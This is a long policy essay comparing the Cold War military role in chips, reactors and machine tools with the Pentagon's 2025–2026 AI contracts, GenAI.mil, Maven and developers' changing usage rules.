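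Official interest in AGI is recent. In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall said many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might arrive soon or discounted the possibility. Beall, who had worked at the Pentagon, thought the country might have only three years to prepare and wanted the government to have plans ready for extreme measures, including nationalisation.

Two months later, Senator Rounds introduced a bill for an *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) at the Pentagon. In December, Congress included such a committee in its annual defence act, the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), but named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Section 1535 requires the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services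 are members.

AGI disappeared from the name but not from the duties. The committee has to:

- write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- forecast which technologies could lead there, from frontier models and agents to computer chips modelled on the brain;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against their use of it;
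- work out how commanders could keep oversight of such systems and override them;
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that the Pentagon would need.

Its report is due by 31 January 2027, with a public version of the unclassified part, and its mandate ends in December 2027. Congress has asked here only for a study, not a system. The estimate of money and infrastructure is the part most likely to lead to purchases, and it could show whether the Pentagon expects to pay for developing AGI or only for using it.

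Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, recommends something close to the second option in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He expects that once AGI makes intelligence abundant, the shortages will be in whatever turns a design into a working weapon. He writes that the White House and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are already working on the AI, so the Pentagon should invest in factories that can switch products quickly, test ranges, laboratories, and satellite links to bring back data from the battlefield. He would keep the factories busy with steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons.

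These are Lavelle's personal views, but they fit the cost comparison well, because the cheapest general system for a military is one that others have paid to develop. If the Pentagon followed his advice, it could take AGI very seriously and still spend most of its money on drones and factories.

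## What happened when the military was the main early customer for other technologies?

A military that wants a general AI system can wait for civilian customers to pay for most of its development, whereas during the Cold War civilians often waited for the military. The US government, mainly its armed forces, bought early chips, reactors and automatic machine tools that few private customers wanted at the price, and most of the civilian market came afterwards. These cases support, to some extent, premises 3 and 4 of the military-demand argument, that military money can decide whether a technology gets built and what it is like. Civilians benefited much more from some of these technologies than from others.

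### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out how to manufacture them. Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, aerospace and military systems were among the few uses in which small size and low power consumption outweighed these drawbacks. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided not to use chips in its new 360 series of computers.

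Two government decisions created the market for integrated circuits. In 1962, NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, gives yearly sales figures compiled by the economist John Tilton. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

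| Year | Government share | All US shipments ($ million) | To government ($ million) | To everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 148 | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 228 | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 312 | 115 | 197 |

Tilton estimated the government figures for the first three years. "Government" also includes NASA and several other civilian agencies, so the military share was lower. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives a different series, with the government's share at 55% in 1965 on the same total of $79 million. The two series agree on the general picture, and in Mowery's the share falls to 36% in 1969 and 10% in 1978.

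The government's share fell even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years. Civilian sales grew faster, largely because chips had become cheap. Mowery reports Tilton's finding that production costs fell by 20–30% each time the total number of devices made so far doubled. Manufacturers learned from their mistakes and threw away fewer faulty chips.

Suppose the first 100,000 chips cost $20 each to make, and civilian customers will pay no more than $5. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 25%, the cost drops below $5 only after manufacturers have made 3.2 million chips. Somebody has to buy nearly all of those at prices civilians would refuse, and in the 1960s the government did. Electronics World (1965) projected that the average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. If prices followed costs, at Tilton's rates this would take between about eight and thirteen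 doublings.

The government also paid suppliers as work progressed, which gave them cash and reduced their risk, and it gave them detailed feedback on their products. It bought from newcomers too. New firms received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959 but made 63% of the industry's sales.

The military also insisted on a "second source", meaning another American manufacturer that could make an identical chip, so that one company's production problems would not delay a missile. To meet this condition, firms had to share their designs and much of their manufacturing knowledge. A 1956 antitrust settlement had a similar effect, because it led the telephone company AT&T to license its semiconductor patents to everyone at nominal rates.

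The armed forces were better at buying the integrated circuit than at planning for it. The Army spent $26 million on small modules, the Navy worked on thin films, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. According to Slomovic, the integrated circuit fitted none of these programmes. Kilby worked without government funding, although his employer knew that the military would pay well for smaller electronics. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. The figure is round and Noyce sold chips to the military, but it fits the pattern of firms spending their own money in the hope of large orders.

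Without Apollo and Minuteman, chips would probably still have reached civilians, but later. The first commercial computer to use them shipped in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, and IBM's first followed in 1969. By then the government had paid for the most expensive part of learning to make chips.

### A computer that needed fifty government orders

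IBM's decision to develop the 650 computer is close to the marginal version of the claim. In the early 1950s, when IBM was deciding whether to put the machine into full-scale development, it forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government. Mowery calls government procurement "crucial" here because those 50 expected sales influenced IBM's decision to go ahead.

IBM went on to sell 1,800 of them, more than any other computer of the decade. If the government bought only the 50 that IBM expected, it accounted for less than 3% of sales. Someone looking only at final sales would conclude that the government hardly mattered. The case isn't conclusive, since an order can influence a decision without being necessary for it. The case also shows how badly a developer can underestimate civilian demand. IBM's forecast for all customers was about a seventh of what it sold, and with a better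 forecast it would not have needed the government.

### Nuclear power reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The US Navy wanted reactors for submarines. According to a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory (2021), a warship's reactor has to survive shocks and violent motion, run quietly, go many years without refuelling, and be simple enough for sailors to operate and mostly repair at sea. An electricity company, by contrast, cares mainly about the cost of power and can refuel whenever it likes. The Navy compared several designs, including ones cooled by helium and sodium, and developed the pressurised-water reactor,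 a type of light-water reactor, for its fleet.

Di Nucci, in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, attributes the early commercial success of light water reactors to this military research and to close ties between industry and government. The economist Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate because it was adopted early and developed heavily, even though experts considered other designs better, an outcome economists call lock-in.

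Early military buying can leave a country with the more expensive design even when every customer chooses sensibly. Suppose the first reactor of design A costs $1 billion, the first of design B costs $900 million, and the cost of each design falls by 20% every time the number built doubles. The Navy chooses A because it fits in a submarine, and builds eight. The eighth costs about $510 million. An electricity company can then buy a ninth A for about $500 million or a first B for $900 million, so it buys A, which makes A cheaper still. The eighth B would have cost only about $460 million, but no single customer wants to pay for the first seven.

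This describes what happened only if the neglected designs were better, which is disputed. The Breakthrough Journal points out that government laboratories, and occasionally companies, did build other types of reactor in the 1960s and 1970s. Sodium leaked and caught fire, metal parts corroded or became brittle, and the reactors were expensive and often out of service.

This weakens Cowan's argument without refuting it. First attempts usually go badly, and the Navy had paid for light water's first attempts. The troubles of a few early sodium reactors are therefore weak evidence of how later ones would have performed, but there is also no reason here to think they would have been better than light water. The Navy very probably gave light water its lead, but it is uncertain whether civilians lost much as a result.

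### Numerically controlled machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts metal into parts. Until the mid-twentieth century, a skilled machinist usually controlled it by hand. With numerical control, a programmer turns the drawing of a part into coded instructions, and the machine follows them from a tape.

The idea came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. In 1949 he persuaded the Air Force to pay for its development, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952. In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian Noble (1979) estimates that the military had spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology by 1959.

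Hardly anyone outside the military wanted numerically controlled machine tools at first. The Air Force and MIT campaigned to interest manufacturers, but by 1953 only one machine-tool builder had put in its own money. In 1955, supporters of numerical control persuaded the Air Force to change an order for conventional automatic machines into one for numerically controlled machines, even though the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid for more than 100, put them in its suppliers' factories, and covered installation, maintenance and training. Research spending by machine-tool builders rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

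The Air Force was buying machines to make aircraft parts with complicated curves. It wanted control along as many as five axes, the separate directions in which the tool or the part could move or turn. It also wanted all its suppliers to use one programming language, so that it could move work quickly from one factory to another in a war. The result was APT (Automatically Programmed Tools).

The programming language APT was flexible, but it needed large computers and programmers with mathematical training. Even the aircraft companies resisted it, because many already had simpler languages of their own that worked. They gave in because their Air Force contracts reimbursed the costs. Small firms had no such contracts to pay for APT, and they couldn't win any without using it. In 1971 these firms made up 83% of the metalworking industry. Noble argues that the APT standard held back simpler languages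 for a decade, and that machine builders with government-funded customers had no reason to design anything cheap.

He also describes an alternative called "record-playback", in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. Small shops could have used this without computers or programmers. General Electric and Gisholt developed versions in 1946–47, but neither really marketed them. Noble thinks managers rejected the method largely because it left control of the work with the machinist. One General Electric engineer told him that numerical control gave control to management, and that he saw no reason why management shouldn't have it.

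Noble concedes that record-playback could not make the four- and five-axis parts that the Air Force required, so the Air Force had a sound technical reason to choose numerical control for them. His complaint is more persuasive about the many simpler parts made elsewhere. But his own explanation makes the Air Force less important for those parts, since managers who wanted control over machinists would have had a reason to prefer numerical control anyway.

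In an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and the journalist James Fallows both objected to parts of his later book on the subject. Fallows admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and destroys their skills. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool software company, replied from experience that numerical control can make small workshops more flexible, because they constantly change what they produce. Fallows agreed, but thought Kuttner exaggerated how widely small shops had adopted the technology.

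Kuttner had a product to sell, and Noble (2011) calls *Forces of Production* a contribution to the labour movement in a new preface. Noble also notes that vital Air Force records had been destroyed before he began, so his account depends heavily on interviews and other archives.

The Air Force's requirements may have set small American firms back a decade, but they did not fix the technology permanently. As computers became smaller and cheaper, manufacturers built them into the machines. Japanese firms did especially well with these machines, and by 1982 Japan was the world's largest producer of machine tools.

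### Arriving after the civilian market

By the end of the 1970s, the military was no longer the main customer for chips. The government bought about 10% of American integrated circuits, and those made to military specifications often performed worse than civilian ones because weapons programmes took so long. Many manufacturers no longer wanted military business because the military needed chips that tolerated extreme temperatures and radiation, ordered them in unpredictable quantities, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service.

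The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) describes the Pentagon's response, the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme. The Pentagon planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years on advanced military chips, but the programme ran for ten years, from 1980 to 1990, and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery concludes that it failed to meet its objectives because the government had little influence in a market dominated by civilian products.

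Slomovic, writing while the programme was still running, judged the technology more favourably. The first chips met their target of a fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips of the time. But only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. The managers of other weapons did not want to risk an expensive new part, though the armed forces had taken that risk with Minuteman in 1962.

Secrecy was another obstacle. The Pentagon restricted civilian use of the new techniques to keep them from the Soviet Union, but the participating companies had invested about $300 million of their own and wanted to sell to civilians. Intel refused to take part, partly because of the possible restrictions, and developed its own advanced chips. It could do this because it had plenty of civilian customers.

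The government then took a different approach with Sematech, a research consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987. The federal government initially paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Supporters argued that the military needed a healthy civilian chip industry but could no longer sustain one through its own purchases. The money therefore went into manufacturing methods that also suited civilian products. It is disputed whether Sematech did much good, since American firms recovered partly because their Japanese rivals declined. But it is a useful precedent for a government that wants to keep commercial AI developers in business, because defence money supported the industry without turning it into a military supplier.

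The Pentagon also paid for AI itself in these years. From 1983 to 1993, its research agency, DARPA, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. DARPA tied the research to three military projects: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

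The programme supported useful research but did not achieve machine intelligence, and DARPA gradually shifted to high-performance computing. It never led to a product that the armed forces bought in large numbers, as they had bought chips for Minuteman, so it could not lower costs or set a standard that civilians had to follow. An AI customer has to want something that developers can nearly make already, as was the case with guidance chips in 1962 but not with machine intelligence in 1983.

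### Evidence from larger samples

Four or five famous technologies are a poor sample, because historians pay more attention to successes and scandals than to military purchases that changed nothing. Three groups of economists have looked for more general effects.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen compare industries across developed countries, as well as firms in France. They find that private firms spend more of their own money on research when the government spends more on research in their industry. Governments might fund industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is, so the economists use changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics. Their finding supports Noyce's account of the chip industry, at least on the direction of the effect.

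Belenzon and Cioaca study government purchases instead of research grants in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*. They link American companies' government contracts to the scientific research they publish, and find that firms do more of this research when they can expect the government to buy the results. Texas Instruments behaved similarly in the 1950s. The finding also supports the idea that a guaranteed market can make firms invest before they have a product.

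In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman study Chinese facial-recognition AI companies with contracts from public security agencies. Some agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a company a lot of data, while others had few. Comparing the two groups lets the economists partly separate the value of the data from the value of the money. Companies with access to more data later produced more commercial software. The customers were mostly police, not armies, but the study shows that a security contract can help a firm's civilian business by providing data as well as revenue.

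The Pentagon's suppliers may have fewer opportunities to take that route. A face on a street camera looks much like a face at an office entrance, so the same training data serve both markets. Sonar recordings and intercepted messages have fewer civilian uses, and secrecy rules may prevent a developer from using them in a public model.

All three studies measure how much firms invest or produce. None settles whether military money led firms to the wrong design, because money spent developing a badly chosen reactor would also count as research spending. The studies are much better evidence for premise 3 than for premise 4.

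### When does a military market seed a civilian one?

Chips and reactors illustrate two patterns, seeding and lock-in. In seeding, military orders support a technology until it is cheap enough for a much larger civilian market. In lock-in, military orders establish a design that civilians keep using even though another might have suited them better. The two can happen together because both result from each order making the chosen design cheaper and better understood than its rivals.

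Military demand helped make silicon the basic material of the semiconductor industry. Early transistors used germanium. In 1954 a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications. The military paid the higher price because it needed devices that worked over a wider range of temperatures. With that support, production of silicon devices overtook that of germanium devices in 1966. Silicon also suited civilian users, because it turned out to be better for making integrated circuits.

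So the most important condition is how closely military needs match civilian ones. Computer makers wanted small, reliable chips almost as much as missile designers did, but a workshop making simple brackets had no use for machine tools with five-axis control.

A buyer is also more likely to impose its own peculiarities on everyone else if it specifies a method rather than the performance it needs. For chips, the armed forces mostly described the performance they needed and let companies find a way to provide it. With machine tools, the Air Force went further and pushed a particular programming language on the whole industry.

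Competition makes bad lock-in less likely. Second-sourcing and cheap patent licences gave many firms access to chip technology, so they could try different designs and adapt them for civilian use. In contrast, only firms that could afford to join an expensive consortium had much say in APT. The military paid generously for both chips and machine tools, so high prices do not explain the difference. Chip makers still had a strong reason to cut costs, since they could see a large civilian market ahead.

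AI differs from the early cases because its civilian market came first. Armed forces bought most of the early chips, but they now supply only 0.2% to 3% of the leading AI developers' revenue. That is less than the government's 10% share of the chip market when the Pentagon began trying, unsuccessfully, to regain influence. Judging by this comparison, the military is unlikely to determine the design of AI systems now through purchasing power alone.

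Seeding a civilian market would also have to work differently for AI than it did for chips. Chips became cheaper because factories made more of them, whereas most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first customer uses it. Buying more copies of an existing model does little to make the next one cheaper to develop. A military could seed civilian AI by helping to pay for that development or by supplying useful data.

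If premise 1 were true, the IBM 650 would be the closest precedent. The military would supply the last part of the money for a new model, and civilians would get most of the benefit once a cheaper model matched it. This could recur with every generation of models, whereas the chip industry needed military support mainly at the beginning.

Lock-in would then depend on how much military customers had shaped the model. A developer can fairly easily put different restrictions on one model for different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, but changing what the model learned in training is harder. If military money led developers to concentrate on cyber operations and war planning rather than, say, medicine, civilian customers would get a model trained with those priorities and might not be able to afford a separate one.

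## How do defence contracts change what AI developers build?

Defence contracts have so far changed the military versions of AI models, the software and computers around them, and the developers' usage rules. No public evidence shows that the contracts have changed the general models behind everyone else's products. But the agreements the Pentagon signed in 2025 include exchanges of information that could change those models without outsiders noticing.

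How far a change spreads depends on when the developer makes it. The developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, which gives the model most of its knowledge and skill. Further training then teaches it how to behave, including when to refuse a request. Finally, the developer adds filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and connects the model to other software. The developer can give one customer its own filters, or a copy of the model with some extra training. But the first stage is too expensive to repeat for one buyer, so a change there usually reaches everybody.

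### Paid prototypes

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It did not specify at the time which missions they would support (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gave more details, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers. The news site had sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

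All four companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. Anthropic planned to identify where AI could help most, then build working prototypes on the Pentagon's data, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*.

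A prototype of this kind starts from an existing model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) called its approach "commercial-first" and wanted the companies to develop workflows for AI agents. That work changes the software built on top of the general model but not the model itself.

The first payments were also far too small to steer frontier development. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. The contract database HigherGov lists $1,999,999, which is 1% of the contract's ceiling. OpenAI earns that much in about 20 minutes at its current rate of revenue.

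The Pentagon later added more items to the list of what it was buying, but the government blacked out their descriptions before releasing the papers. According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. This is a big change from November 2024, when Fortune (2024) described the military's work with generative AI as mostly small projects and tests.

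### Exchanging information and staff

A defence contract would most plausibly influence a company's general model through an information-sharing provision that appears in all four agreements. Under this provision, the companies can receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", along with the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. They can also receive benchmark datasets, which are sets of test tasks with a way to score the results.

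Benchmarks influence what developers build because developers use test scores to decide how to train. If two mixtures of training data produced equally good results on civilian tests, a developer would probably choose the one that scored higher on the Pentagon's intelligence-analysis tasks, even if no contract required it. Every customer would then get the resulting model.

The contracts also mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could refer to the general models or only to the military prototypes. Either way, the contracts show what the two sides planned to exchange, which is weaker evidence than a record of a developer changing its training. Secrecy rules also limit this exchange.

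The companies also influence the Pentagon. They agreed to comment on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and predict trends. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises (simulations of real-world situations) and forecast the risks of coming models. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Through this advice, the companies can steer the Pentagon towards what they already plan to build.

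Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products and would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is strongest where the Pentagon has no other source of expertise. This often seems to be the case, since the reason given in the contracts for the arrangement is that the developers know better what is coming next.

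The government's own testing is hard to judge from outside. Retired general Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more open about working with the four companies to understand how they test their models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that even basic information is missing about which systems the Pentagon adopts and how well they work.

Military needs can also reach a developer through its staff. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help it use the system. They can work even in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. OpenAI also says that safety researchers with security clearances will help improve its systems over time. People in these jobs will learn what officers find frustrating and may tell colleagues who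 work on the next general model, but nobody has shown that this has affected its training.

Developers may also learn less from military use than these arrangements suggest. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether US forces had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran, he did not know.

### Special versions and the disputed clause on refusals

AI models sometimes refuse requests, usually because of how their developers trained them. ChatGPT, for instance, will not help a member of the public rank targets for a drone strike. Military customers have a reason to want different behaviour, and in January 2026 Hegseth publicly criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars" (Fortune, 2026).

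According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, one of the released papers is an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype contract, numbered P00003. The paper lists work for OpenAI that includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

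OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed contract omits it.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. The government then changed its account of the document several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

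A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government both signed an expanded version P00003 on 6 February. The signed version could have had the same number but different wording, so this doesn't settle the matter. The Intercept is not a disinterested party, because it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, but its account includes both denials in full. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered the story on 13 September, but the signed text does not seem to have become public since.

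The Pentagon very probably asked for a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. There is no proof that OpenAI agreed, and both parties' denials make it less likely. A later contract, signed on 27 February, still has a heading for testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything under it. So special military models seem to have remained part of the deal, whatever their refusal rate.

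It is also unclear what "minimal" would have meant, because the document doesn't specify which requests the model should accept. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards, but it could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals. Suppose intelligence analysts send a model 1,000 legitimate requests and it refuses 200 because the reports they want summarised mention bombs. A copy trained to accept those requests would refuse far less often, and it could still refuse to help design a biological weapon.

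OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company won't provide models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". It also says that other AI laboratories have reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on written rules. If so, models that refuse fewer requests would be fairly common, but OpenAI made this claim while defending its own deal against comparison with its competitors'. Anthropic has at least confirmed that it built custom models for national security customers.

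### Why developers prefer a separate version

Even a developer willing to reduce refusals for the military would normally do so in a separate version. Suppose it earns $50 billion a year from civilians, and a military would pay $500 million a year for a model that refuses less. If changing the general model lost the developer 2% of its civilian revenue, it would give up $1 billion to gain $500 million. A separate version costing $50 million a year would bring in the same military revenue without driving away civilian customers.

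The calculation changes if civilian demand is small. At $2 billion of civilian revenue, a 2% loss is $40 million, which is less than the separate version costs, so the developer would do better to change the general model for everyone. If premise 1 were true, military customers could therefore have more influence over the general model without paying any more.

A developer may also change its general model to improve a skill that both civilians and militaries want, such as finding flaws in software. It is then very hard to tell how much military demand influenced the change, since civilian demand alone might have led to the same model.

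### Secure hosting and technical requirements

Military customers also have requirements for where a model runs. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks allows it to run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI says this restriction makes it impossible for its models to power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The company also keeps control of its filters and can update them.

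Cloud hosting changes how the military accesses a model but not what the model can do. If a model had to run on a drone, the developer would have to make a much smaller one, which could become a separate line of development. OpenAI has ruled this out for now.

For unclassified work, a model has to pass the Pentagon's security checks at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. These checks can take months. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI website for staff (Harper (2026), *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). In June OpenAI expected it to be available there in early July (Konkel and Kelley (2026), *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and "after months of security testing" (Tucker (2026),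 *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The contracts mostly seem to set out military goals and security conditions and leave the design of the models to the companies. In this respect they resemble the military's early chip orders more than the Air Force's machine-tool programme, which imposed one programming language on its suppliers. The redacted passages could contain more detailed demands.

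### GenAI.mil and Maven

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In August the site added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Before it opened, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI, some of them through "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and other government offices. By September 2026, 1.7 million of roughly 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

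Graham (2026) published a higher figure in the same month, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That one-week figure exceeds the total of 1.7 million, so the officials were presumably counting different things or using figures from different dates. On either count, use has spread very quickly.

The new models are military versions, but public descriptions of them mostly cover the product built around the model. ChatGPT Mil has chats, shared files, offline search, and custom assistants for jobs such as filling in travel forms. Grok for Government has reusable "playbooks". DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* mentions no retraining for war. These versions may have had some, but office tasks such as filling in travel forms would hardly require it.

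Maven is closer to combat. This Palantir software combines military data and lets officers analyse it with AI models from several suppliers. It has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and the Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). One broad product has therefore replaced several narrower ones, as the cost comparison between general and narrow systems would predict for analysis work.

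Maven also shows how replaceable the general model can be. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved all of Maven's work from Claude to other developers' models within months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had an interest in presenting the move as a success, but if he is even roughly right, much of what makes Maven military is in Palantir's software and the Pentagon's data, and the models did not need to be built for it from the start.

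Michael thinks it was a mistake to rely on a single model, because the leading developer can change every month. Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon more leverage over contract terms, but each developer can then expect only part of the Pentagon's business, and so has less reason to design a general model around that customer's needs.

### Who leads development?

Some officials find the government's tools far behind the ones they can buy themselves. One anonymous official told Vincent in September that, by their own estimate, 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox, did not let other programs use its models directly, and did not let users build agents.

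The complaint about agents is puzzling, because the Pentagon had said in the spring that staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil. The word "agent" may mean different things in the two statements. A custom assistant that drafts a travel form is much easier to provide than one that can act across a user's email and files.

The models were also slightly behind. When ChatGPT Mil opened, its users got GPT-5.4 Terra and did not yet have GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's latest model in that line. But most of the official's complaints were about connections to other software, and a newer model would not fix those.

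The lag suggests that commercial developers build for civilians first and the Pentagon later adapts the result to its own networks. In 2026 Pentagon staff were asking for things that civilians already had, and the Pentagon had largely replaced its own models with commercial ones. In the early 1960s, by contrast, the military was buying chips that most civilian customers did not yet want.

The Pentagon's 203-day wait for a chatbot suggests that it was not directing frontier development. But a customer can help shape a product and still receive it late, so the delay does not rule out military influence on design. GenAI.mil's office tools are also a poor guide to what the Pentagon uses on its most secret networks.

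The Pentagon doesn't always want the most capable model either. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, worries that it lacks the computing power to put AI into everything. He wants to reduce running costs by matching the size of the model to the job. For office work, at least, the military is accepting "good enough" models much as a company would, which weakens premise 2.

### Developers' rules and the prospect of later contracts

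The Pentagon has had a clearer effect on the rules for using models than on the models themselves. Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for warfare and weapons development. It removed the ban so its work with the Pentagon could go ahead, according to The Washington Times (2024).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on military use and weapons development |
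| 2025 | Google drops its ban on using its AI for surveillance and weapons |
| June 2025 | OpenAI announces its Pentagon pilot and says all uses must follow its usage policies |
| February 2026 | OpenAI accepts "all lawful" uses on GenAI.mil, and later on classified networks with some stated limits |
| March 2026 | OpenAI and the Pentagon add explicit limits on domestic surveillance |
| May 2026 | At least seven companies agree to put their technology on classified networks |

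The most important change, between June 2025 and February 2026, was to the terms of use. Under the earlier terms, which OpenAI described when it announced the pilot, the company could forbid a legal use by writing a policy against it. Under the later terms, which allow "all lawful uses", only the law and any exceptions in the contract limit use. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept these terms for GenAI.mil.

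OpenAI says its classified agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the published wording prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the weapons and surveillance rules in force at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits.

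It is also unclear what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked something lawful. The contract permits all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters. The section on "System Oversight" might answer this, but the government blacked it out. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section.

A developer can also improve its terms after signing, at least when the deal is public and the Pentagon wants to keep the supplier. Days after signing its deal, OpenAI obtained wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quotes Sam Altman admitting that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

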